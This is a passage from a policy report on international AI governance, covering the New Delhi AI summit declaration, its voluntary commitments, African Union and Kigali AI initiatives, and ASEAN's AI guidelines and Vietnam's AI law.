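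"Security aspects" here could mean protecting models from theft and tampering or protecting people from attackers who use AI, and a government could sign with either in mind. The sentence leaves open who should test a model, whether the test should come before release, and what should happen when a model fails. Voluntary measures by companies come before policy frameworks in the list. This order matches the approach of India's own guidelines from November, though it may mean nothing.

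Those guidelines were far more specific about dangers than the declaration. Ravindran's committee listed six classes of risk, and only one, national security, roughly matches anything in the declaration, which refers just to "security". The declaration does not use the words "risk" or "harm", and it does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, deepfakes, surveillance or discrimination.

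Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is a crude measure, since safety was the whole subject at Bletchley. But governments have also dropped the word "safety" elsewhere. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

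The United States and Britain had both stayed out of the Paris statement, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues take their endorsements as a sign of India's success in balancing different approaches to AI. That may be part of the explanation, but Britain had objected in Paris that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about AI's effects on national security. The New Delhi declaration does not mention national security at all, so the same objection should have applied. A simpler explanation is that signing required nothing of them. At the summit, the American delegation strongly rejected any mechanism for governing AI globally. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that Washington's signature might still reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but a signature that required nothing is weak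 evidence of it.

### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

The Trusted AI Commons is the clearest example of a consultation proposal that became part of the summit's outcome. It is the "AI Safety Commons" from CeRAI's meeting in Chennai, renamed but with most of its contents intact.

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, gives an account of the framework document. The starting point is that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI, but many lack the money, expertise and institutions to apply them. The commons is supposed to help by collecting:

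- tools for evaluating models
- benchmarks
- frameworks for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses
- instruments for auditing AI systems
- methods for reducing bias

The collection is open to everyone and federated, so its material can be held in different places by different owners. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group is to meet twice a year, and networks of volunteers contribute the contents. Each country can take what it wants and fit it into its own rules. According to CPPR, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by February 2026, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain, but not the United States. Nigeria is missing from the list for the declaration, however.

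CPPR illustrates the benefit with a government, such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's, that wants to buy an AI system and check it for fairness. With a shared benchmark, its officials would not have to design the test themselves, a real gain for a ministry with two people working on AI. But they would still need access to the model, some computing power and test data that resembles their own population. If the system failed, the framework would not oblige the vendor to fix it, since participation creates no duties or liability. Developers can also train on open benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less meaningful.

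It is unclear how much of this exists in practice. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, includes the framework, but as of early December 2026 there is no clear public sign that the secretariat is operating or that any government has used the collection for testing.

*What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) finds that two earlier Indian projects of this kind have had only modest results so far: a collection of examples of digital public infrastructure from India's G20 presidency and a cybersecurity portal that India has promoted at the UN. Basu argues that repositories appeal to India because they let it lead the developing world without taking a position that might annoy Washington, Beijing or Moscow. He grants that such collections are useful to poorer countries and come without conditions, but warns that a list of "best practices"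 can leave out people who disagree with that label.

The OECD already runs a competing online catalogue of AI tools and metrics, and recently asked developers to contribute open-source tools for safety and evaluation. India's version needs to offer something else, such as tests in languages that the OECD's contributors do not cover.

The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons is a separate project that collects examples of AI in use. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal traditions. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped build the collection, say that it will need constant upkeep, a permanent home and stable funding to stay reliable. They also want it to include failures. Both points apply at least as strongly to a collection of safety tests, where an outdated entry could give a ministry false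 confidence.

The working group's other product is the Guidance Note on AI Governance, which seems to have come out of the Chennai discussions on putting governance principles into practice. If so, both topics on CeRAI's programme led to summit documents, even though the meeting lasted only one day. But the note has very little standing, because it is voluntary and the governments recognised it only briefly, at the end of the sentence on the commons.

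### The companies' commitments

On 19 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies and other developers signed. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI as signatories. Singh and colleagues also list Amazon.

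There are two voluntary commitments. Under one, developers will publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and economic change. Under the other, they will strengthen their evaluations of AI systems across languages and cultural contexts, particularly neglected ones, with an emphasis on real uses in the Global South. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduces two commitments but reads out four, the last three of which are versions of the same one.

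Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents the two pledges as "a pair of safety commitments". That description is generous, because the usage pledge is about economic statistics. These could be very useful to a labour ministry in Manila or Nairobi, but a developer can publish them every month and still release a dangerous model.

The language pledge has a better claim to being a safety measure if developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in languages such as Khasi or Hausa, as well as whether it answers correctly. Testing only for correct answers would improve the product. Vaishnaw described the aim as making AI work effectively across languages and countries, which is closer to this narrower test.

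Even so, the language pledge is probably the most concrete gain for the Global South from the summit. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. The pledge also covers a subject that governments left out of the declaration, which does not mention languages. But compliance will be hard to check. Vaishnaw's announcement included no deadline, list of languages or outside body to review the results, so a company could translate one existing benchmark into Hindi and reasonably say that it had kept its word.

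### What happened to particular requests

Several of the meetings before the summit produced requests specific enough to look for in the outcome:

| Request | Place | Trace in the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An open collection of safety tests and tools | Chennai | The Trusted AI Commons |
| Help with putting governance principles into practice | Chennai | The guidance note |
| Training suited to people's level of education | Guwahati | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
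| Social protection for people who lose their jobs to AI | Guwahati | None in the declaration |
| A global fund for AI infrastructure | Cairo | No fund, but a voluntary charter on access |
| A global fund for multilingual AI | Cairo | No fund, but the companies' language pledge |
| An AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board | Johannesburg | None |

A resemblance between a request and a summit outcome does not prove influence. Almost every government wants more AI training, so the reskilling principles, which 24 countries endorsed, would probably exist without the Guwahati meeting. The unusual requests are better evidence because they are unlikely to have reached the summit by another route. Of these, the safety commons got through with the support of the head of the relevant working group, but the Johannesburg forum does not appear in the outcomes.

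Money also seems to have mattered. The proposals that were adopted each led to a document, a website or a promise by a company. Those that would have needed a budget or a new international body were not adopted, at least not in that form. Research ICT Africa credits India with widening participation but calls the governance commitments "operationally thin". It also regrets that the summit created no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had at least produced one on AI and the environment.

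### The safety coordination session

People discussed severe risks in New Delhi, mostly outside the official negotiations. AI Safety Connect, an organisation that tries to involve more countries in frontier AI safety, held a full day of panels and demonstrations on 17 February, as well as closed meetings with scientists and companies. On 20 February it ran a one-hour session on international coordination. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

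Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, moderated the panel and argued that middle powers and poorer countries could shape the behaviour of AI developers by pooling resources, using their markets as leverage and trying new kinds of regulation. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a notice from an Indian government agency, describes the session as being about developing economies, but Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia was the only panellist from a developing country's government. The others were Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore; Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD; Sangbu Kim, a vice president of the World Bank; and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

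Teo gave the most useful account of what a small country can do about technology it does not control, using an example from her earlier work on Singapore's airport. An Airbus A380 disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft has to wait before taking off. A transport minister cannot guess the safe distance, so officials need research first, then tests and simulations, including in tropical storms. Countries also need compatible standards, because airlines have a problem if every airport picks a different distance. Teo argued that AI policy lacks most of these steps between the science and the rule.

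Cormann wanted coordinated transparency and incident reporting. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks under a code of conduct that began with the G7. He thought they should next share information on failures and near misses. This could eventually lead to an international incident centre that passes alerts between governments and AI laboratories, with no legal or commercial penalty for a company that reports in good faith. Cormann also said developers should occasionally slow down or even pause to test their systems, which goes further than anything in the declaration.

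Donahoe asked Gobind what ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, should do in the next 12 to 18 months to make its new AI safety network work. Gobind mostly gave conditions rather than tasks. He said that discussion of AI risks has to continue when governments change, each country needs an agency that can enforce its rules, and somebody has to study the dangers of the next generation of technology. He named scams, deepfakes and threats to children and older people as harms.

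At the end she asked all five what to put first over the next year or two, and they answered briefly:

- Teo: an updated list of research priorities and better testing tools
- Cormann: fast work on everything, because no single measure is enough
- Gobind: permanent institutions
- Kim: money for safety from the design stage onwards
- Tallinn: a slowdown, and more transparency about what the heads of AI companies know

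The five answers are sensible, but they are separate priorities, and the panel did not agree on a joint list of tasks or a timetable. Kim and Tallinn had nearly opposite views of what poorer countries can do. Kim said that countries with little capacity cannot foresee new threats, and that their only option is to work closely with advanced companies and governments and learn from them. Tallinn thought that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, and could stop the race to build superintelligence if it understood the danger. He added that projects costing billions are almost impossible to carry out if they are illegal, so the sums now going into AI make it easier to govern.

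Kim's description fits most ministries today. Tallinn's would fit only if dozens of governments acted together against the wishes of Washington and Beijing, and the declaration those governments had just endorsed does not contain the word "risk".

### The dispute over "impact"

Some critics object that the summit's focus on "impact" pushed severe risks aside. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned beforehand that the summit's other aims depended on safety, and noted that India's own safety institute was missing from the agenda.

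Others object that the summit served the AI industry. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* that countries of the Global South are offering their resources, land and populations to help AI companies grow. Investors announced more than $200 billion for AI in India that week, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. CPPR adds that heads of government and chief executives had their own prominent meetings, while trade unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. It also says that hardly anyone on the formal programme discussed the market power of a few companies.

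Defenders reply that the critics' idea of safety is too narrow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, written before the summit, lists disinformation, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of data-labelling workers as harms that fall hardest on developing countries and rarely get priority. Research ICT Africa makes the same argument about targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. On this view, a summit about how AI works in Lagos or Dhaka is about safety. Singh and colleagues go further and treat access and development as organising principles in their own right, rather than as matters to take up once safety is settled. They are not neutral, since they work at Carnegie India, which was a partner of one of the working groups.

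The text fully supports the critics' view on severe risks. It is less certain that the focus on development was the reason. The United States had refused to sign in Paris and opposed global governance of AI on principle, so it might not have signed a declaration with strong language on frontier models, whatever the summit's theme. India may have preferred a weak text that every major power would sign.

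The criticism that the summit served industry fits the declaration less well. The declaration refers to industry-led voluntary measures and does not mention market concentration, which supports the criticism. But governments also called for affordable AI resources and praised open-source applications, which the largest closed developers have no particular reason to like. The investment deals are better evidence for this criticism than the declaration.

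The defenders' argument is good, but it does little to justify this declaration. If local harms are the safety questions that matter to most people, a text written with those people in mind should mention some of them. The declaration covers access in almost every part but has nothing on disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, elections or the people who label data. The subject wasn't taboo, since one of the summit's side documents is titled *AI and Child Safety*. The Oxford researchers had also proposed a report led by developing countries on the benefits and risks of AI in the places where people use it, as a counterpart to the existing international report on AI safety. IndiaAI's list of outcomes has no such report. The declaration omits both severe risks and local harms, so it is difficult to argue that it left out one to address the other.

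The two camps also need some of the same things. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the next summit to discuss an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to its tools. Such a body could check both whether a model helps with biological weapons and whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic. It would need funding, and the text that governments endorsed in New Delhi provides none.

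## Africa: continental strategy, research institutes and the Kigali summit

Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while 52 had signed one in Kigali ten months earlier. African governments are therefore quite willing to sign declarations on AI, at least when the meeting is in Africa and the text concerns their own needs. Since 2024 they have also adopted a continental strategy, announced a $60 billion fund and appointed a council. Very little of this concerns frontier AI, and there is little evidence of the money for the fund.

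### The African Union's strategy

The main policy text is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers from the 55 member states of the African Union (AU) adopted in Accra in July 2024.

Officials of the African Union (AU) Commission, the AU's civil service, led the drafting, with technical support from UNESCO. The acknowledgements name about fifty people. Nearly all worked for AU bodies, regional economic blocs, UN agencies, the African Development Bank or Smart Africa (an alliance of governments that promotes digital policy), or sat on the AU's working group on AI. Three are listed without an institution, and two of them run organisations outside government: Linda Bonyo, who founded the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. No university appears on the list. Academics may have commented, since the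 AU reported after a ministerial meeting in 2024 that it had consulted a wide array of stakeholders, but the acknowledgements don't show what they asked for.

Safety and security take up about two of the strategy's more than sixty pages. The strategy defines a safe system almost entirely in terms of security: intruders cannot get in, data does not leak, and any breach is quickly spotted and isolated. It sorts the threats from generative AI into three groups. Digital threats include fraud, cyberattacks and illegal surveillance. Political threats come mainly from synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical threats arise as AI is used in critical infrastructure and weapons.

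The footnote to this list leads to a British government paper, an annex to the discussion paper on frontier AI that Britain published before the Bletchley summit. One of the most specific passages on safety in Africa's own strategy therefore came at least partly from Britain, though there is nothing wrong with borrowing a sensible list.

The drafters were more original in how they classified risks overall. Okolo and Raji identify four classes in the strategy:

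- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that use up scarce water
- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The African classification links its first class of risk to the continent's experience of oil spills and pollution from mining. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. The African approach is better at including harms that European lawmakers might overlook, but the EU's is more useful to a regulator because each level comes with its own duties. A ministry that files a hiring tool under "structural risk" still has to work out what to do about it.

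The continental strategy mentions severe risks briefly, recommending that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". At the 2024 meeting on the draft, Lesotho's minister Nthati Moorosi asked that work on the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) take Africa's needs into account. But the strategy assigns nobody to study severe risks. Its planned centre of excellence on AI safety and security would cover threats to digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

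### The timetable by late 2026

The AU gave itself five years, from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and new institutions. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. With a few weeks of the first phase left, the results are uneven:

| Planned in the strategy | State by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
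| Five-year implementation plan | The AU described one as in use in April 2025 |
| National AI strategies | Six in mid-2024, about 13 strategies or draft policies by July 2025, more on the way |
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | At work since 2025 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | No centre; in April 2026 ministers asked the AU to explore a more general one |
| Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security | No sign of one under that name |
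| Regional fund for responsible AI | No fund by April 2026, when ministers asked the AU to hurry |
| Midterm review | Due in 2027 |

The number of national AI strategies has risen, but by less than it appears, because the AU's count of six covered only stand-alone strategies, while Okolo and Raji's 13 includes draft policies. Governments are still adding to the total. Gabon's officials and development partners have reviewed a draft for 2026 to 2030, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). Regional blocs have also started, and a draft for the East African Community was before ministers in November, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026).

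The expert group is the clearest success. In June 2024, the AU's Peace and Security Council asked for an advisory group. *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*, by the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa, treats it as the body the strategy proposed. The Commission issued terms of reference in February 2025, and Samson Itodo now chairs the group.

In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), adopted on 16 April, ministers asked the Commission to speed up the creation of an African fund for AI and to "explore" an African centre of excellence, both of which are still missing. The continental strategy had planned a centre specialising in safety and security, whereas the council's would do research, coordinate policy, build capacity and help bring AI into peace and security work.

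UNECA's *Cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) describes an international conference that opened in Addis Ababa in June. This seems to have been the closest event to the annual conference the AU had promised, but UNECA did not present it as that conference.

The delay in agreeing a common African position on AI matters more for influence abroad than the other delays. In the strategy, the AU planned to agree common positions before major global events. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees this plan as the part of the strategy of most interest to other regions, because it lets countries without much technology settle their priorities together before a negotiation reaches its last stages. But in April 2026, after the New Delhi summit and less than three months before the first UN dialogue, the ministers were still asking the Commission to finish a Common African Position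 on AI.

### The Kigali summit and its declaration

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but the AU strategy did not exist until after the Seoul summit, so the Paris summit was the first that could mention it. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the AU strategy among existing initiatives it acknowledges and names the Kigali summit, then still to come, as one of the next milestones. Seven African countries and the AU Commission signed it. This was a brief mention, but neither the preamble nor the seven themes of the New Delhi declaration gave the AU's priorities more recognition by name.

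Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025 with the World Economic Forum and its Rwandan affiliate, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda). The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that more than 1,000 people attended. According to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), the theme was economic opportunity for Africa's workforce.

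The Global AI Summit on Africa produced the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to The Star (2025), the Kenyan technology company Qhala helped bring the governments together, along with Smart Africa and the Rwandan centre, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch. The 54 signatories are 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are the only African members of the United Nations that did not sign. Congo was accusing Rwanda of backing rebels in eastern Congo at the time, which may explain its absence.

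The signatories made promises about skills, data, computing power, markets, investment and governance. They want regional data centres, open African datasets and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They cited the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as background, but the text does not contain the word "safety" or any promise to test models. The closest it comes to addressing safety is a principle that safeguards must prevent harm, and support for an African AI Scientific Panel to promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and social effects.

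The panel could still be useful for safety, because ministers need someone to tell them which harms are actually occurring. But Smart Africa did not mention the panel when it announced the members of the Africa AI Council, the summit's other new body.

### The fund and the council

The declaration's best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI put the worldwide need for AI capacity-building at no more than $1 billion a year. The African fund would also pay for infrastructure and company growth, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the declaration should explain where such a large sum will come from.

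The signatories gave none. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) found the fund "largely on paper" nine months later, with no formula for contributions and no public timetable. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. A Moroccan official was encouraged that somebody had at least costed the fund. The article contains mistakes, such as listing Congo as a signatory, but the AU ministers' request in April 2026 to speed up an African AI fund supports its main point. Another bad sign is that it is unclear whether they meant the Kigali fund or a separate one.

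The council has made more progress. Smart Africa's board named 15 members in November 2025, after more than 400 applications, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ran the selection. Seven members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight sit as independents:

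| Background | Independent members |
| --- | --- |
| Large foreign technology and telecoms companies | Google, Microsoft, Orange |
| AI company founded in Africa | InstaDeep |
| Philanthropy | Gates Foundation |
| University | University of Pretoria |
| Language technology | Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Media | Tunisie Haut Débit |

"Independent" here means independent of governments. Google and Microsoft sell the products that African rules would cover, so they have an interest in the council's advice on governance. They also have computing power and money that the continent needs, which is presumably why they are there. Nobody on the list represents an organization that works mainly on AI safety.

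The Africa AI Council first met in person early in 2026 (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). It has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help them. Experts and officials will work in short sprints, each on one question from a working group. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement included no dates for the first sprints and no account of how participants will be chosen. A single question with a deadline is a better format than another declaration, but so far the results are appointments and plans.

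### South Africa's G20 presidency

In its strategy, the AU had also hoped to use its G20 membership, and South Africa's presidency in 2025 was the obvious chance to do so. South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The G20 leaders' declaration in Johannesburg that November welcomed an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary platform to support the AU strategy with computing power, training and datasets.

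The initiative is a good example of an African priority reaching a text that major economies accepted, but it is also another voluntary platform. The United States took over the G20 presidency after the Johannesburg summit, which made it the government best placed to keep the initiative on the agenda, but it had stayed away from the summit and taken no part in agreeing the initiative.

### Kenya's seats

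Kenya is represented in about as many of these bodies as any African country. It is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and its minister sits on the Africa AI Council. In Paris, Kenya joined Morocco, Nigeria and six countries from other regions in helping to found a platform for public-interest AI.

Only Kenya's network seat bears directly on frontier AI, but the country had no dedicated safety institute when the network formed in November 2024. The seat still has some value because Kenyan officials can hear how other members test models and object if the guidance assumes equipment that few African ministries own. But Singapore gained influence in the network by having its institute write a technical paper, and a government needs testers to do that.

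Kenya's government opened a draft national AI strategy to public comment in January 2025 and launched the final version, for 2025 to 2030, in March. According to News Ghana, the strategy focuses on data sovereignty and support for the government's economic programme. On that description, it is mainly a plan for building an AI sector and keeping control of Kenyan data.

A separate bill from 2023 would create a professional society for robotics and AI and introduce licences. Okolo and Raji list human safety among its five principles, but they report criticism that the bill is narrow and hard to enforce and could slow innovation. Nigeria has a more general bill that would require risk assessments. It does not sort risks into levels, so a chatbot for farmers and a system that controls a power station could face the same requirements.

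Kenya's largest recent AI meeting, the Nairobi AI Forum, was also about growth. The governments of Kenya and Italy held it with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports more than 500 participants, including officials, executives and financiers, and describes discussions of infrastructure, investment and the use of AI in education, farming and energy. This focus makes sense for a country with Kenya's needs, but it means that the most prominent African seat in the safety network belongs to a government whose AI policy is mostly about something other than safety.

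### Research institutes and their routes to governments

Several African research groups could supply the missing work on safety. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, covers AI alongside other digital policy. The ILINA Program in Nairobi focuses on severe risks from highly capable AI. Strathmore University, also in Nairobi, has a centre for technology law, and Amani Africa in Addis Ababa follows the AU's security decisions. In June 2026, a consortium of African and European organisations launched a four-year project on African perspectives in global AI rules (Whitehead, 2026, *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*).

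Research ICT Africa probably has the best connections. It convenes the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of activists, and the AU Commission's Information Society Division, whose head helped lead work on the continental strategy. APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026) describes the latest session, five and a half days in Accra devoted mainly to AI governance. Judges, members of parliament, regulators and journalists came from at least 13 countries, and one aim was to prepare them for negotiations such as the UN dialogue. Training future participants is slow, but it addresses a problem the AU itself identified, that few African officials can follow the technical discussions.

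Such access has so far done little to advance the institute's boldest proposal. Chetty, writing as its executive director, made the proposal in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* after a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2025. She proposed that independent national safety institutes oversee enforceable standards for the whole industry, and that generative models pass mandatory national safety and security tests before the public can use them.

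Later policy shows little sign of that recommendation. The AU ministers called in April 2026 for regulatory frameworks suited to local conditions, transparency and meaningful human control, but not for tests before release. In New Delhi, governments had endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", close to the opposite of what Chetty wanted. AU policy does resemble another of her requests, for research on risks in the Global South, but the AU had called for African-led research on AI risks a year before she wrote, so she can't have been the source.

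CIPIT, a centre at Strathmore University, argued for home-grown AI regulation based on African values and experience, much like the AU ministers' demand for "context-specific" rules. This resemblance is poor evidence that the university changed anyone's mind. CIPIT made the argument in a commentary on the continental strategy after ministers had adopted it, and the strategy already promised an Africa-centric approach. Most likely, researchers and officials held the same view.

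Universities have one direct route to influence policy through Vukosi Marivate, a professor of data science at the University of Pretoria, who is a member of the Africa AI Council. His position is weaker than Ravindran's was in India, because he is one of 15 members and none of the council's six working groups is specifically about safety.

### The dispute over priorities

African researchers disagree about which risks deserve this limited attention. Okolo and Raji give priority to unequal access. The cost of training a leading model may reach $1 billion by 2027, far more than any African research institution can spend, and only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against 67% worldwide. African researchers struggle to collect and process local data, so models from rich countries become the standard whether or not they suit local needs. On this account, many harms people call safety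 problems arise because only some people can afford to build and study AI.

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) focus on more immediate dangers. They welcome the AU ministers' more sober tone, but want more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, which are already common in African conflicts. They are also concerned about automation on a continent with many unemployed young people, data centres' use of water and energy, and authoritarian governments' use of facial recognition. They also worry that different parts of the AU are starting separate AI initiatives. This concern is fair, since the AU already has an advisory group, a strategy from another department and an official AI champion, Ethiopia's prime minister Abiy Ahmed.

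The case for working on severe AI risks in Africa begins with the continent's exposure to them. A model that helps criminals attack a bank or a power grid can be in use in Lagos on the day it is released in California, and most African governments have fewer specialists to deal with the consequences. An accident with a much more powerful system would also affect countries other than the one that built it. ILINA works on these risks, and Moorosi's remark about alignment suggests that at least some ministers are interested in them. But an African government can do little about how a company in California trains its models, whereas it can do quite a lot about a facial recognition contract.

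Chetty belongs to a group that refuses to choose between addressing AI's current failures and the risks of superintelligence. She starts with ordinary failures, in which a system passes its tests in controlled conditions but goes wrong with real users. She argues that developers can test only for problems they know about and that their safety pledges are voluntary. The same weaknesses lead her to ask whether people could keep control of superintelligence. She wants international red lines and early warning indicators that explicitly include risks in the Global South and to marginalised groups.

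Her criticism is persuasive, because voluntary pledges and narrow tests are a problem for both kinds of risk, but her position is weaker on who would do the testing. Fifty-four national institutes, each testing every new model, would need far more staff and money than are available, and a developer could release its model late, or not at all, in a small market that demanded its own test. One shared centre for a regional bloc, or for the continent, would represent a larger market and need far fewer specialists. In 2024 the AU promised a similar body, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, but without the power to delay a release.

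## Southeast Asia: ASEAN guidelines and Singapore's research meetings

The African Union promised a regional centre for AI safety in 2024 and has yet to build it. Southeast Asian leaders made a similar promise in October 2025, and nine months later their officials were still working on it. Singapore has meanwhile acted on its own. It has twice brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on what AI safety research should cover, and in September 2026 it proposed a UN convention on the subject. Much of Southeast Asia's influence on AI safety therefore comes from Singapore, a rich city of about six million people.

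### How ASEAN makes AI policy

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. It decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text, and it has no body like the European Commission to enforce one. Its digital ministers, who meet once a year, handle most AI matters. Below them is a Working Group on AI Governance, which also deals with outsiders on AI, according to *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Texts that need more authority go to the leaders' summit. The chair changes every year and brings its own priorities, much as the hosts of the AI summits do.

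### The Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

ASEAN's basic text is its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the digital ministers endorsed in Singapore on 2 February 2024. Singapore had led the drafting since August 2022. *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an ITU database entry by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the main contributors, including the member states, six ASEAN partners (among them the United States, China and the EU), and companies and associations such as Gojek, Salesforce, EY and the US-ASEAN Business Council. The list includes no university or trade union, and the three government bodies that IMDA names separately are all Singaporean.

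The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN, 2024) is mainly for organisations that build or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, and security and safety, and gives advice on applying them. For example, an organisation should assess how much harm a system could do and then choose how closely people supervise it. A person can make each decision, a person can watch and step in, or the system can run alone. The advice covers only "traditional" AI, the kind that classifies, predicts or recommends. Work on the Guide began three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text only lists six risks from generative AI and recommends adapting the Guide to cover it.

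Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide does not override any national law. The usual explanation is that the members are too different for common rules. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* cites differences in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs make a similar case for guidance in the National Law Review. The council praised the Guide after contributing to it, and it represents companies that would have to obey any binding rules. But the explanation is plausible, since some member states had no AI strategy when the drafting began.

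Consensus doesn't rule out binding agreements, however. ASEAN has finished negotiating a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which includes cooperation on AI. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in July that it was due for signing in November. ASEAN governments are evidently willing to bind themselves on trade, but have so far chosen not to do so on AI safety.

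ASEAN's digital ministers launched the part on generative AI in Bangkok in January 2025. It is also voluntary, according to *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025). All the member states helped write it, and they consulted experts from the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's internal AI programme is also one of the four case studies, and the economic forecast in the introduction comes from its research.

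ASEAN (2025) made recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. They are for ASEAN as a bloc rather than for national governments, and each comes under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". Frontier risks get one page, marked "for future consideration". That page mentions AI helping people with weapons and people losing control of AI, but adds that highly advanced models were not yet widespread in the region. It also suggests that ASEAN hold forums on safety research and help national AI safety institutes communicate.

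IMDA hoped that governments without AI policies would use the Guide to write rules in line with it, but national rules clearly based on it are hard to find. In the documented cases of borrowing, the Guide's drafters took material from existing policies in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Officials may well consult the Guide without citing it, but the region's first comprehensive AI law seems to follow a different model.

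### Vietnam's law and Singapore's guidance

Vietnam's risk-based AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Laws of this kind impose stricter duties on riskier systems, covering documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, traces this approach to the EU. In Vietnam, systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

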